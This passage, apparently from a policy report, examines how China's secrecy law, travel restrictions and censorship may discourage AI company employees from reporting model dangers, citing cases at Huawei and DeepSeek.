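China's secrecy law adds to the uncertainty. A revision that took effect in May 2024 requires officials to protect "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but could cause harm if leaked. People with access to state secrets need permission to travel abroad, and restrictions can continue for a time after they leave the job. An engineer at a private developer might not know whether a test result for a powerful model counts as secret until someone accuses her of leaking it.

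Some AI staff in China have also faced travel limits. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. Both measures make it harder for an employee to meet a foreign journalist or safety researcher in person, though neither was aimed at whistleblowers.

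Employees of Chinese AI companies sometimes speak out. In July 2025 an anonymous writer who claimed to work on Huawei's Pangu models alleged on GitHub, an American website, that the team had copied competitors' models and presented them as its own. Huawei denied copying. That November, Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told a government-backed conference in Wuzhen that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society, particularly on jobs. Neither person reported that a particular model was dangerous.

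Silence from other Chinese employees would be hard to interpret. They might be afraid, or they might see less to worry about because their models are less capable. Some may have reported a danger to a ministry that kept the report secret, which would be good information flow but poor transparency. Censors could also have removed public warnings before foreigners noticed them. Interviews with people who have left Chinese developers could help separate these explanations, although those who still have family or business in China would have reason to be careful.
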